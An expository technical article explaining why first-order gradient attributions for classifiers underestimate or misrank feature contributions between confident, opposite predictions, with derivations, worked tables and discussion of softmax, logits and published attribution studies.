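# Why first-order gradient explanations fail between two confident, opposite predictions

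## Gradient explanations as tangent approximations

A gradient explanation describes how steeply a machine-learning model's output rises or falls as each feature of a particular input changes. Researchers use these explanations mostly on classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. They are useful for neural networks because a network has no readable rule for its decisions and calculating its gradient takes little compute. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gave an early general version, and within a few years the idea had spread to deep networks for images.

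A first-order gradient explanation replaces the classifier with its tangent at one input, which is accurate close to that input. But the tangent fails to explain why the classifier gives one input a probability near 0 and another a probability near 1, because the output is almost flat at both inputs and nearly all of the increase happens between them.

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and computes an unbounded score for each class, the logit z. A final function turns the logits into probabilities. With many classes this function is the softmax:

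p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, and the softmax reduces to the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is now that difference. Solving p = σ(z) for z gives the log-odds, z = log(p/(1−p)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, 5 to about 0.993, and −5 to about 0.007. Below, f is the output to be explained, either a logit or a probability. An input pair consists of x₀, with a probability near 0 for some class, and x₁, with a probability near 1 for the same class. Their difference is Δ = x₁ − x₀.

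The gradient ∇f(x) is the vector of partial derivatives of f, one per feature. For a neural network, a single backward pass of the algorithm used in training (backpropagation) produces all of them. The first-order Taylor expansion uses the gradient to predict the output at a displacement δ from x₀:

f(x₀ + δ) = f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀)·δ + R

The remainder R is everything the first two terms miss, and dropping it leaves the tangent. The tangent is appealing as an explanation because the dot product ∇f(x₀)·δ is a sum with one term per feature. These terms form an attribution, a list of numbers that divides a prediction, or a difference in predictions, among the input features. Higher-order terms mostly multiply several features together, and it is not obvious which feature should be credited with the product. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) give this reason for keeping only the first-order terms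 in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*.

### Saliency maps, gradient × input and Taylor decomposition

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) start from a model whose class score is linear in the image, S_c(I) = w_c·I + b_c. There, the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from linear, so they expand it to first order around the given image I₀ and use the gradient at I₀ in place of the weights. The saliency map is the absolute value of that gradient, arranged in the shape of the image. For a colour image, each pixel takes the largest magnitude among its colour channels. They interpret the bright pixels as those that need the least change to affect the score the most.

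The maps contained information about where objects were, even though Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only to name the object in an image, using 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, their top-5 error in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry. But a saliency map shows only the slopes at I₀ and doesn't involve a second image or a displacement.

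Gradient × input adds a displacement. It multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's own value, and Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, identify the result as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if someone set the input to zero. Putting δ = −x into the expansion around x shows why:

f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σᵢ xᵢ ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input explains a prediction relative to a baseline, here the all-zero input. It takes the gradient at the input x and follows the tangent from x back to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), incorrectly describes the method as the first-order term of an expansion around the origin. That expansion would use the gradient at zero, which gives a different answer whenever the slopes at zero and x differ.

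Nothing obliges the baseline to be zero. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, write the general form as slope times change from the baseline, with an explicit approximation error, and recover gradient × input as a special case. They also describe a bias that the zero baseline brings in. Measured from a black image, a white pixel has changed by about 255 and a black pixel by about 0, so a black object earns almost no credit even if the classifier depends on it. For an input pair the natural baseline is the other member of the pair, and the estimate of feature i's share becomes

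aᵢ = ∂f(x₀)/∂xᵢ · Δᵢ

or the same expression with the slope at x₁. This is gradient × difference, and the slope in it is an endpoint gradient, which uses no information from between the two inputs. The shares add up to ∇f(x₀)·Δ. They therefore miss the true difference f(x₁) − f(x₀) by exactly R, and the method lacks completeness, the property that attributions sum to the exact difference between the two outputs.

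Taylor decomposition chooses its second point differently. It expands f around a root point x̃, an input at which the output is zero, so that the first-order terms have the whole of f(x) to account for:

f(x) = Σᵢ ∂f(x̃)/∂xᵢ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε

Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a building. The root point is the same picture with the building blurred out, so the difference x − x̃ contains only the building, and the trees and sky around it receive nothing. The root should remove the object while changing x as little as possible, so they look for the nearest one by minimising ‖ξ − x‖² over valid inputs ξ with f(ξ) = 0. A nearby root also helps keep ε small. The search takes a lot of computation, and it may fail because the problem need not be convex. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach and colleagues,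 2015) had already set out an alternative that passes the output's value back through the network layer by layer and needs no second point.

Expanding around a root point has a further problem if f is non-negative, as Montavon and colleagues assume. A differentiable non-negative function has a minimum at each of its roots, so its gradient there is zero. The expansion then has no first-order terms, and ε holds the entire output. Their networks avoid this only because rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, w·x + b), have a corner at zero, where one can use the slope from the active side.

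Their own experiment shows how much of the output an explanation can miss even when the root is nearby. The network received an image of two handwritten digits side by side, passed it through 400 ReLUs and summed the results. Its training target was 100 if one digit was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 if neither was. For the nearest-root method, they accepted the closest point at which the output had fallen below a tenth of its original value. The resulting pixel scores fell short of the output by a large fraction. Accepting an approximate root can account for at most a tenth of the output, so any further loss must come from the Taylor remainder. This remainder is never negative, because a sum of ReLUs is convex and a convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. The first-order terms can therefore fall short of the output but never exceed it.

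### Two questions

Two questions about a prediction are easy to confuse: how a small change to the input would affect the output, and what accounts for the difference between the outputs at two given inputs.

Wherever f is differentiable, the gradient gives its exact rate of change at x₀ in any direction u, which is ∇f(x₀)·u. Baehrens and colleagues present their explanations as directions in which to move a data point to change its label. They trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to separate the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species, then took gradients of a smooth approximation to it. For *Iris setosa*, which has smaller petals than *versicolor*, increasing petal size moves the flower toward the *versicolor* class. For *Iris virginica*, decreasing it does. The two explanations therefore give petal size opposite signs, and each is correct at its own flower's position but would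 not describe the classifier at the other's.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use a car detector to show what sensitivity analysis explains. The method scores each pixel by its squared partial derivative, which answers "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than "what makes this image a car?" The sum of the scores supports this distinction, since it equals ‖∇f(x)‖² and not f(x). Samek and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map can highlight the flowers because repainting those pixels as rooster would raise the score. This correctly answers the first question, but it doesn't explain the label "rooster", since yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

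The second question about the car detector implicitly compares the car with something else, which a root point or a baseline specifies. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) makes the comparison explicit by describing a user who takes two similar inputs with different predictions and wants to know which changes between them were responsible for the difference in output. Gradient × difference offers an answer to this second question using only information suited to the first, and the quality of that answer depends entirely on the remainder.

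### How large the remainder can be

Taylor's theorem guarantees that R shrinks faster than the displacement as the displacement goes to zero. About any particular displacement it is silent. A usable bound needs a limit on how fast the gradient changes. Suppose that for any two points a and b on the segment from x₀ to x₁

‖∇f(a) − ∇f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖

Then the error of the tangent obeys

|f(x₁) − f(x₀) − ∇f(x₀)·Δ| ≤ ½L‖x₁ − x₀‖²

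Doubling the distance from x₀ quadruples the error bound. The constant L depends on the whole segment, so it cannot be determined from the gradient at x₀ alone.

The bound follows from an exact identity, which Sarpong and Commey derive in two steps. Let g(t) = f(x₀ + tΔ) be the output along the straight line between the inputs. By the chain rule g′(t) = ∇f(x₀ + tΔ)·Δ, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus g(1) − g(0) is the integral of g′. Hence

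f(x₁) − f(x₀) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀))·(x₁ − x₀) dt

Since Δ does not depend on t, the right-hand side is the average gradient along the line, dotted with Δ. The endpoint estimate swaps that average for a single sample from one end. Its error is the integral of [∇f(x₀ + tΔ) − ∇f(x₀)]·Δ, which is at most Lt‖Δ‖² at each t, and integrating t from 0 to 1 supplies the factor of one half. (The method known as integrated gradients keeps the average and reads each feature's share from it.)

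The mean value theorem gives the same fact in another form. Somewhere on the segment lies a point c with

f(x₁) − f(x₀) = ∇f(c)·Δ

By the mean value theorem, the tangent at some point c on the line between the two inputs gives the correct total change in output. The theorem does not give the location of c, and even at c the gradient may divide the total among features differently than the average gradient does. When the two predictions are confident and opposite, the total is close to 1, so the slope along the line at c must be close to 1/‖Δ‖, however flat the function is at either end.

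Sarpong and Commey use f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ as a running example, where the subscripts number the features. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the output rises by 1. The gradient at any point is (x₂, x₁). At the first input it is (0, 0), so gradient × difference predicts no change, and at the second it is (1, 1), so the predicted change is 2. The average gradient along the line between the inputs is (½, ½), which gives the correct change of 1. Here L = 1 and ‖Δ‖² = 2, so the bound allows an error of up to 1, and both endpoint estimates are off by exactly that much.

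Rescaling the estimate to the right total fixes such errors only if the gradient keeps its direction. For the same function, moving from (0, 1) to (1, 2) raises the output by 2. The gradient at the start is (1, 0), so any multiple of it attributes nothing to the second feature. The average gradient is (1.5, 0.5), which attributes part of the rise to that feature.

The bound is no help between two confident, opposite predictions. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 along the line, with zero slope at both ends. This is roughly true of a probability, since the sigmoid flattens at its extremes. The output rises most if its slope increases as fast as L allows until the midpoint and then decreases at the same rate, which gives a total rise of L‖Δ‖²/4. A rise of 1 therefore requires L to be at least 4/‖Δ‖², so the error bound, L‖Δ‖²/2, is at least 2, twice the full range of a probability. The actual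 error is 1, because the tangent predicts no change while the output goes from 0 to 1.

### ReLU networks and linear regions

Many of the networks that people explain with gradients use ReLUs, which are linear on either side of their corner. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's logit is an exactly linear function of the input, so the tangent equals the logit and the remainder is zero. Sixt and Landgraf define a linear region as the set of points that share one gradient and can be connected by a path along which the gradient stays the same.

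All the error therefore comes from crossing between regions. If the line from x₀ to x₁ passes through regions with gradients g₁, g₂, …, g_m, and spends a fraction ℓ_k of its length in the k-th, the integral above becomes a finite sum:

f(x₁) − f(x₀) = Σ_k ℓ_k g_k·Δ

Gradient × difference at x₀ uses g₁ for the whole path. For example, the single unit f(x) = max(0, x − 1) has slope 0 between x = 0 and x = 1, and slope 1 between x = 1 and x = 2. Its output rises by 1 from x = 0 to x = 2, but the estimate is 0 using the gradient at x = 0 and 2 using the gradient at x = 2.

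No finite L exists on a segment that crosses a boundary where the gradient jumps, so the quadratic bound does not apply. A fixed network still has finitely many regions and hence a largest gradient norm K, so the error cannot exceed 2K‖Δ‖. Sixt and Landgraf's conclusion that the error has no bound once the second point lies outside the input's region is therefore not strictly correct. But K depends on the whole network and cannot be inferred from the gradient at x₀. Deng and colleagues avoid the corners by replacing the ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation. This restores a finite L, but L grows as the approximation gets closer.

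For ReLU networks without bias terms b, gradient × input is complete, but only for comparisons with the zero input. Scaling an input to such a network by a positive factor t scales the output by t as well, and differentiating f(tx) = t·f(x) with respect to t at t = 1 gives ∇f(x)·x = f(x). Montavon, Samek and Müller reach the same result by placing a root point arbitrarily close to the origin on the segment between the origin and x, which stays in x's region. Sarpong and Commey's statement that gradient × input is complete only for linear functions is therefore too strong. For a pair of inputs, applying the identity at both shows that gradient × difference at x₀ misses the true difference by (∇f(x₁) − ∇f(x₀))·x₁, which is zero if the inputs share a region and can be large otherwise.

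Montavon and colleagues designed deep Taylor decomposition, which is built on the root point, to get around the difficulty by expanding one neuron at a time, from the output back to the input, so that each root is easy to find. Sixt and Landgraf proved that this does not enlarge the space in which a valid root may lie. Each root must still fall within the linear region that the rest of the network imposes, and if the roots do not vary with the input inside a region, the method reduces to the gradient at x times the difference from the root. They then tested where the roots fall in an untrained three-layer network with ten inputs and random weights. On 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root, which must agree if the two points share a region. None of the four standard rules for choosing roots passed on every input. One counterexample is enough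 to refute a guarantee, but the test gives no failure rate for trained image classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, leaving each one tiny.

Two inputs with opposite predictions can lie in the same linear region. In logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a linear logit, every pair of inputs does. The tangent to the logit is then exact over the whole distance between the two inputs, but the tangent to the probability still fails because the sigmoid is nonlinear.

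## The gradient of a probability near 0 and 1

In logistic regression the size of the error follows from the sigmoid alone. Differentiating σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) gives

σ′(z) = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = p(1 − p)

where p is the probability at logit z. The slope is largest at p = 0.5, where a small increase in the logit raises the probability by a quarter as much. It is 0.09 at p = 0.9, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to the input is

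∇p(x) = p(1 − p)∇z(x)

When the logit is linear, z(x) = w·x + b, its gradient is w everywhere, and w·Δ is the difference between the two logits, z₁ − z₀. Gradient × difference at x₀ therefore adds up to p₀(1 − p₀)(z₁ − z₀). This sum and the actual change in probability both depend only on z₀ and z₁, however many features the input has.

### A pair with opposite logits

Suppose x₀ has logit −a and x₁ has logit a. The true change in probability is

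σ(a) − σ(−a) = tanh(a/2)

The slope p(1 − p) is the same at both ends, because moving from one to the other only swaps p and 1 − p. The logits are 2a apart, so the endpoint estimate is 2a·p(1 − p). Writing the slope as 1/(4cosh²(a/2)) and dividing the true change by the estimate gives

tanh(a/2) · 4cosh²(a/2) / (2a) = 2 sinh(a/2) cosh(a/2) / a = sinh(a)/a

Here sinh(a) is (e^a − e^(−a))/2, which grows exponentially. The estimate is too small by the factor sinh(a)/a:

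| a | Probabilities at −a and a | True change | Endpoint estimate | Factor sinh(a)/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 and 0.731 | 0.462 | 0.393 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.119 and 0.881 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.047 and 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.271 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 0.0067 and 0.9933 | 0.987 | 0.066 | 14.8 |
| 8 | 0.0003 and 0.9997 | 0.999 | 0.0054 | 186 |

The tangent estimate is fairly accurate for hesitant predictions. For logits of −a and a, the true change is about 1 + a²/6 times the estimate when a is small, and even at a = 1 the estimate is 85% of the true change. From a = 3 onward, each increase of 1 in a more than doubles this ratio. At a = 5, where the classifier is a little over 99% sure of each answer, the estimate is 0.066 and the true change is 0.987.

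The estimate peaks at about 0.45, when a is about 1.54 and the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.82. Beyond that point, the slope shrinks faster than the distance between the logits grows, so the estimate falls as the predictions become more confident, even though the true change grows.

Real pairs are rarely symmetric, so the slopes at the two ends usually give different estimates. With x₀ at logit −5 and x₁ at logit 3, the probability rises by 0.946. The slope at x₀ predicts a rise of 0.053, and the slope at x₁ predicts 0.361. The slope at the less confident prediction gives the better estimate but still misses more than half of the change.

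### Slopes from elsewhere on the line

Averaging the gradients at the two inputs does not fix the estimate. For a symmetric pair, the two slopes are equal, so averaging changes nothing. At a = 5, both slopes are 0.0066 and the estimate stays at 0.066. For the pair at −5 and 3, averaging gives an estimate of 0.207, which is worse than using the gradient at x₁ alone.

The tangent at the midpoint overestimates the change. The logit there is 0 and the slope is ¼, so the estimate is 2a/4 = a/2. At a = 5 this is 2.5, but a probability can't change by more than 1. The estimate is too large because the slope is steepest at the midpoint and falls on either side. With a = 5, the probability makes 77% of its total rise between logits −2 and 2, which is 40% of the distance.

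For the sigmoid, the tangent from the mean value theorem must have a slope equal to the true change divided by the distance, 0.987/10 = 0.0987. The sigmoid's slope, p(1 − p), takes this value at p = 0.11 and p = 0.89, where the logits are about −2.08 and 2.08. These points lie about 29% and 71% of the way from x₀ to x₁. At a = 8, the logits move to about ±2.63. Finding these points requires the outputs at both inputs, which already give the total change that the tangent was supposed to predict.

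The tangent becomes inaccurate long before the steep middle section. When z is far below zero, e^(−z) is much larger than 1, so σ(z) is close to e^z. Raising z by h logits then increases the probability by about e^z(e^h − 1), but the tangent predicts an increase of e^z·h. For h = 0.2, which is 2% of the distance between the inputs at ±5, the true change is 0.221e^z and the estimate is 0.2e^z, about 10% too low. The estimate is 58% of the true change after a step of one logit and about a third after two.

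For a step of 0.2 logits downward from x₀, toward greater certainty, the tangent instead overestimates the fall in probability by about 10%. The upper tail mirrors the lower one, since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so at both ends the tangent is accurate only within a fraction of a logit, however flat the curve looks. On a graph of the probability, the curve and its tangent at −5 are almost indistinguishable for the first logit or so, but only because both changes are small compared with 1. The error is already large relative to the change itself.

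### Adding more Taylor terms

If the first-order term is too small, one might add the second-order term, then the third, and so on. For the pair at ±5, expanding around x₀ gives these running totals for the predicted change:

| Highest order included | Predicted change (true change 0.987) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.394 |
| 3 | 1.458 |
| 4 | 3.973 |

The second-order term helps but leaves more than half of the change unexplained. The third-order total is closest to the true value, but it exceeds 1, and the fourth-order total is four times the true value. The totals overshoot because the sigmoid's first few derivatives at −5 are almost the same as those of e^z, so a polynomial built from them initially follows the exponential, which rises by about 148 between −5 and 5.

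Adding still more terms does not correct the overshoot, because of how the sigmoid behaves at complex values of z. The function is smooth at every real z, but its denominator, 1 + e^(−z), is zero at z = ±iπ, ±3iπ and so on, as *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) shows in the course of a statistical proof. At these points, called poles, the function goes to infinity. A Taylor series converges only within a circle around its starting point that reaches as far as the nearest pole, and this limit applies along the real line too.

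From −a, the nearest poles are at ±iπ, a distance of √(a² + π²) away. The other input is 2a away. The series around one input therefore diverges at the other when

2a > √(a² + π²), that is, when a > π/√3 ≈ 1.81

This corresponds to probabilities of about 0.14 and 0.86, which few people would call confident. For the pair at ±5, the radius of convergence is 5.9 but the distance between the points is 10, so in the long run the terms grow by a factor of about 1.7 per order, with changing signs.

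*Finite size effects in the correlation structure of stochastic neural networks* (2013) computes the sigmoid's radius of convergence numerically and finds that it grows linearly with distance from zero once that distance is large. This agrees with the formula, since √(a² + π²) approaches a. For an input pair, the distance to the other input grows twice as fast as the radius, so Taylor series do not become more useful as predictions become more confident. Starting from the midpoint is somewhat better. The radius there is π, so the series converges at both inputs as long as a is below π, which corresponds to probabilities between about 0.04 and 0.96.

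The same poles affect the training of classifiers. Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, studies the cross-entropy loss, −log p for the correct class, as a training step changes a network's parameters. With two classes and logits that change linearly along the step, the loss has a Taylor series with radius

√(δ² + π²)/D

where δ is the gap between the two logits at the start and D is the rate at which that gap changes. The formula carries over to an input pair. With δ = −a and a gap that changes by 2a over the whole line, the series converges for a fraction √(a² + π²)/(2a) of the way. At a = 5 this is 59%, which ends just past the midpoint. Sao also tested a simpler lower bound on the radius, π/D, by taking single steps of different lengths in six small trained networks. No network failed when the step was shorter than the bound, and failures appeared once it was longer. The experiment moved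 parameters and not inputs, but it suggests that the limit matters in trained networks as well as in formulas.

The first term of the series can be inaccurate even when the series converges. At a = 1.8, just inside the limit, the endpoint estimate is too small by a factor of 1.6. Even when the series diverges, the complete infinite list of derivatives at x₀ determines the sigmoid everywhere, because one can move to a new point inside the circle, expand again there, and repeat. Adding more terms of the original series does not recover the sigmoid beyond the radius, but the derivatives do contain the necessary information, contrary to Sao's suggestion that they "do not fully encode" what happens there.

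A polynomial can approximate the sigmoid well over a wide interval, so polynomials themselves are not the problem either. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* approximates the sigmoid to any desired accuracy over an interval [−R, R] with a single polynomial, whose degree needs to grow only slightly faster than R. It uses Chebyshev approximation, which fits the function across the whole interval. A Taylor polynomial matches the function at one point, and when the two predictions are confident and opposite, that point is in one of the sigmoid's flat parts.

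### Errors of scale and errors of ranking

When the logit is linear, the endpoint gradient still points in the same direction as the average gradient along the line. The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)w at every point, so only its length varies. For a symmetric pair, multiplying every endpoint share by sinh(a)/a therefore gives exactly the shares that come from the average gradient.

Take three features that contribute 6, 5 and −1 to the difference in logits, for a total of 10. If the two inputs have logits of −5 and 5, gradient × difference gives the features 0.040, 0.033 and −0.007, while the average gradient gives them 0.592, 0.493 and −0.099. The signs and proportions are the same and only the scale is wrong, so a gradient taken at the flat end of the curve still correctly identifies the feature that mattered most. Many saliency maps are normalised before they are displayed, which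 hides the error in scale.

The scale matters when comparing explanations across pairs. At a = 3 the endpoint shares add up to 0.271, and at a = 8 they add up to 0.0054, about fifty times less, although the true change is larger. If an analyst averages unnormalised attributions over many pairs to find the features a classifier relies on most, the least confident pairs will dominate the average. A feature that decides only the most confident cases could therefore rank near the bottom. Dividing each pair's shares by their sum and multiplying by the measured change in probability prevents this, provided the logit is linear.

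Adding higher-order derivatives doesn't change the ranking either. The matrix of second derivatives of p, the Hessian, is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)wwᵀ in this case, and multiplying it by any displacement gives another multiple of w. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for ReLU networks with many classes in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*. Explanations that use only the gradient of the loss become parallel to those that also use its Hessian as the predicted class's probability approaches 1 and the number of classes grows, if the remaining classes are equally probable. On 1,000 ImageNet images and the ResNet-50 network, the two explanations, scaled to equal length, were nearly identical for confident predictions and differed more for unconfident ones.

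This does not mean that first-order explanations are most reliable when the classifier is confident. For the pair at ±5, the first- and second-order explanations agree perfectly on the proportions, but their totals are 0.066 and 0.394, while the true change is 0.987. Singla and colleagues measured whether the second derivative changes the direction of an explanation at a single input, so their result doesn't show how well either version predicts the output at a distant input.

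For a two-class network with hidden layers, ∇p(x) = p(1 − p)∇z(x) still holds at each input, so the sigmoid alone never changes how the gradient ranks the features there. But ∇z can change direction between the inputs, so hidden units can cause ranking errors that rescaling the gradient can't fix.

Rescaling also requires a nonzero gradient, and a computer may round a very small one to exactly zero. Most neural networks use 32-bit numbers, in which the largest value below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to 1. This happens at a logit of about 17. If the software then computes the slope from the stored probability, 1 − p is zero and so is every entry of the gradient. The format can hold far smaller numbers near 0, so the gradient there stays nonzero until the logit is below −80. For extremely confident pairs, the gradient can therefore be usable at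 x₀ and all zeros at x₁.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found such rounding in networks whose training had made their logits about 100 times larger than usual. In most cases the probabilities of the other classes rounded to 0, and so did the gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed the same problem in the gradient of the loss, where almost every entry was zero for one image classifier. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient without changing any classification, so the zeros were due to the scale of the logits and did not show that the pixels had no influence.

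### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the final function can change the ranking even if every logit is linear. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p_c = z_c − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

and differentiating both sides gives

∇p_c / p_c = ∇z_c − Σ_k p_k∇z_k

Because the probabilities sum to 1, the first term on the right equals Σ_k p_k∇z_c. Hence

∇p_c = p_c Σ_k p_k(∇z_c − ∇z_k)

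In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) obtain an equivalent formula from the derivative of each probability with respect to each logit, and *Grad-CAM++* (2017) applies it to a network's internal feature maps. The formula compares class c with every other class and weights each comparison by the other class's probability at that input. As *ECSEL* (2026) points out for proportional changes in a feature, increasing the feature raises p_c only if its effect on z_c exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the logits. Lerma and Lucas give the extreme case of a feature that raises every logit equally, which has no effect on any probability even if its effect on each logit is large.

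Separating the size of the gradient from its direction makes the connection with the sigmoid clearer. Let α_k = p_k/(1 − p_c) be the share of the remaining probability that belongs to class k. Then

∇p_c = p_c(1 − p_c) · [∇z_c − Σ_{k≠c} α_k∇z_k]

The factor in front is the slope of the sigmoid, which shrinks in the same way near 0 and 1. In *Why Not Other Classes?*, Wang and Wang (2022) call the expression in brackets a weighted contrast and show that computing the gradient of the probability produces it automatically. With two classes, the only other class always has weight α = 1, but with more classes the weights depend on the input.

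Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, isolate the factor p_c(1 − p_c) by leaving out the gradients of all logits except z_c. This is a convenient way to show the flattening but not a good approximation to the gradient, because the weights on the omitted gradients add up to −p_c(1 − p_c), equal in magnitude to the weight on the gradient of z_c.

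The gradient can contrast class c with different classes at the two ends of an input pair. At x₀, the probability of c is near 0, usually because some class r has nearly all of the probability. Then α_r is close to 1, and the gradient contrasts c with r. At x₁, c has nearly all of the probability, and the gradient contrasts it with the classes that share the small remainder, which may not include r.

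A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a classifier has three classes and two features, u and v, with these logits:

- cat: 0
- dog: 5 − 12u − 3v
- fox: −4 + u − 2v

At x₀ = (0, 0) the logits are 0, 5 and −4, and the classifier predicts dog. At x₁ = (1, 1) they are 0, −10 and −5, and it predicts cat. The probability of cat rises from 0.007 to 0.993. The shares of that rise are:

| Gradient used | Share of u | Share of v |
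|---|---|---|
| At x₀, where dog is the main rival | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| At x₁, where fox is the main rival | −0.006 | 0.013 |
| Average along the line | 0.78 | 0.21 |

At x₀ the gradient gives nearly the right proportions but the wrong scale. At x₁ it compares cat with fox, and u has a slightly larger weight for fox. So u, the most important feature in the change from dog to cat, gets a negative share, which no positive rescaling can correct. Every logit in the example is linear, so the softmax alone causes this ranking error.

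The gradient at x₀ works well here because dog remains the main alternative to cat during most of the rise in cat's probability. If the line between the inputs crossed a region where the classifier predicted fox, the gradient at x₀ would also miss part of the comparison. The gradient of dog's probability at x₁ contrasts dog with cat, since cat has nearly all of the probability there, and it gives u and v the correct proportions of 4 to 1. But dog's probability at x₁ is only about 0.00005, so the estimated shares of its fall are −0.0005 for u and −0.0001 for v, while the true fall is 0.993.

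When a network with hundreds of classes is confident in one of them, the remaining probability may be spread over many rivals instead of belonging to one. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, examined such cases while repeating the experiments of Wang and Wang, who had used only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They selected images below that threshold for a network that recognises bird species. The top class had an average probability of 0.985 on these images. For each image they made one heat map from the logit and one from the probability, using Grad-CAM, a method that weights a layer's feature maps by their gradients. They then blurred everything except the regions that a map marked as positive. The top class's average probability was 0.981 with the logit's map and 0.979 with the probability's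 map, so the contrast with other classes made almost no difference. The maps differed more in the regions they marked as negative. When only those regions were kept, the average was 0.442 with the logit's map and 0.351 with the probability's map.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the rivals' contributions largely cancel when many of them have similar, tiny probabilities. They also measured input gradients on 1,000 random ImageNet images and found that a class's logit tends to have a larger gradient when the logit is higher, so they expect a dominant class's gradient to be about three to four times as large as the others'. If so, the gradient at x₁ points roughly along ∇z_c and contrasts class c with no particular class, while the gradient at x₀ contrasts it with the class predicted there. The blurring results come only from the bird network and one kind of heat map. The maps' normalised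 colours also hide the factor p_c(1 − p_c), which at a probability of 0.985 reduces the gradient to about 1.5% of the contrast in brackets.

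## Choosing which output to explain

Since the factor p(1 − p) comes from the final sigmoid or softmax, the simplest repair is to explain a different output. Common alternatives to the probability are its logarithm, the logit of one class, and the difference between the logits of two classes. For a two-class classifier whose log-odds are linear in the input, and an input pair at log-odds of −5 and 5, gradient × difference gives these totals:

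| Output | True change | Estimate from x₀ | Estimate from x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.987 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Log-probability | 5 | 9.93 | 0.067 |
| Logit difference (log-odds) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The table leaves out the single logit because the two probabilities do not determine how much it changes.

Taking the logarithm of p keeps the gradient from shrinking near p = 0 but not near p = 1, because ∇log p = ∇p/p = (1 − p)∇z. From x₀ to x₁, log p at first rises almost as fast as the log-odds, then levels off just below zero. The tangent at x₀ keeps rising at the initial rate and takes log p from −5.01 to 4.93, which would mean a probability of about 138. The tangent at x₁ is almost flat and misses about 99% of the change in log p.

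Explaining the log-probability of the other class, log(1 − p), swaps these errors between the two inputs. This log-probability falls by 5 from x₀ to x₁, but the estimated change is −0.067 from x₀ and −9.93 from x₁. An analyst who explains the log-probability of the predicted class at each input therefore gets the estimate near zero both times. The errors cancel in the log-odds, log p − log(1 − p), where the estimated change from either input is 9.93 + 0.07 = 10, which is correct.

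The tangent to the log-odds is exact here because the log-odds are linear in the input. In a network with hidden layers, the logits can flatten too, so explaining the log-odds instead of the probability removes only the saturation at the output.

### A single logit

With two classes, the difference between a class's logit and its rival's can rise by 10 because the class's logit rises by 10, because it rises by 5 while the rival's falls by 5, or because the rival's falls by 10. The probabilities are the same in all three cases, but the class's logit changes by 10, 5 or 0. In the earlier example with cat, dog and fox, the logit of cat is 0 at every input, so its gradient is zero and attributes the switch from dog to cat to none of the features.

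Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state the problem in general form. Adding any function g(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), so every probability stays the same at every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇g, and because g is arbitrary, the result can be almost anything. Choosing g = −z_c gives a classifier with identical predictions in which the logit of c is zero everywhere.

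Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this with VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. For any given image, the altered network outputs the same probabilities as the original. But Grad-CAM maps of its logits highlighted the top-left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while maps of its probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the alteration, since the loss does not depend on the added term.

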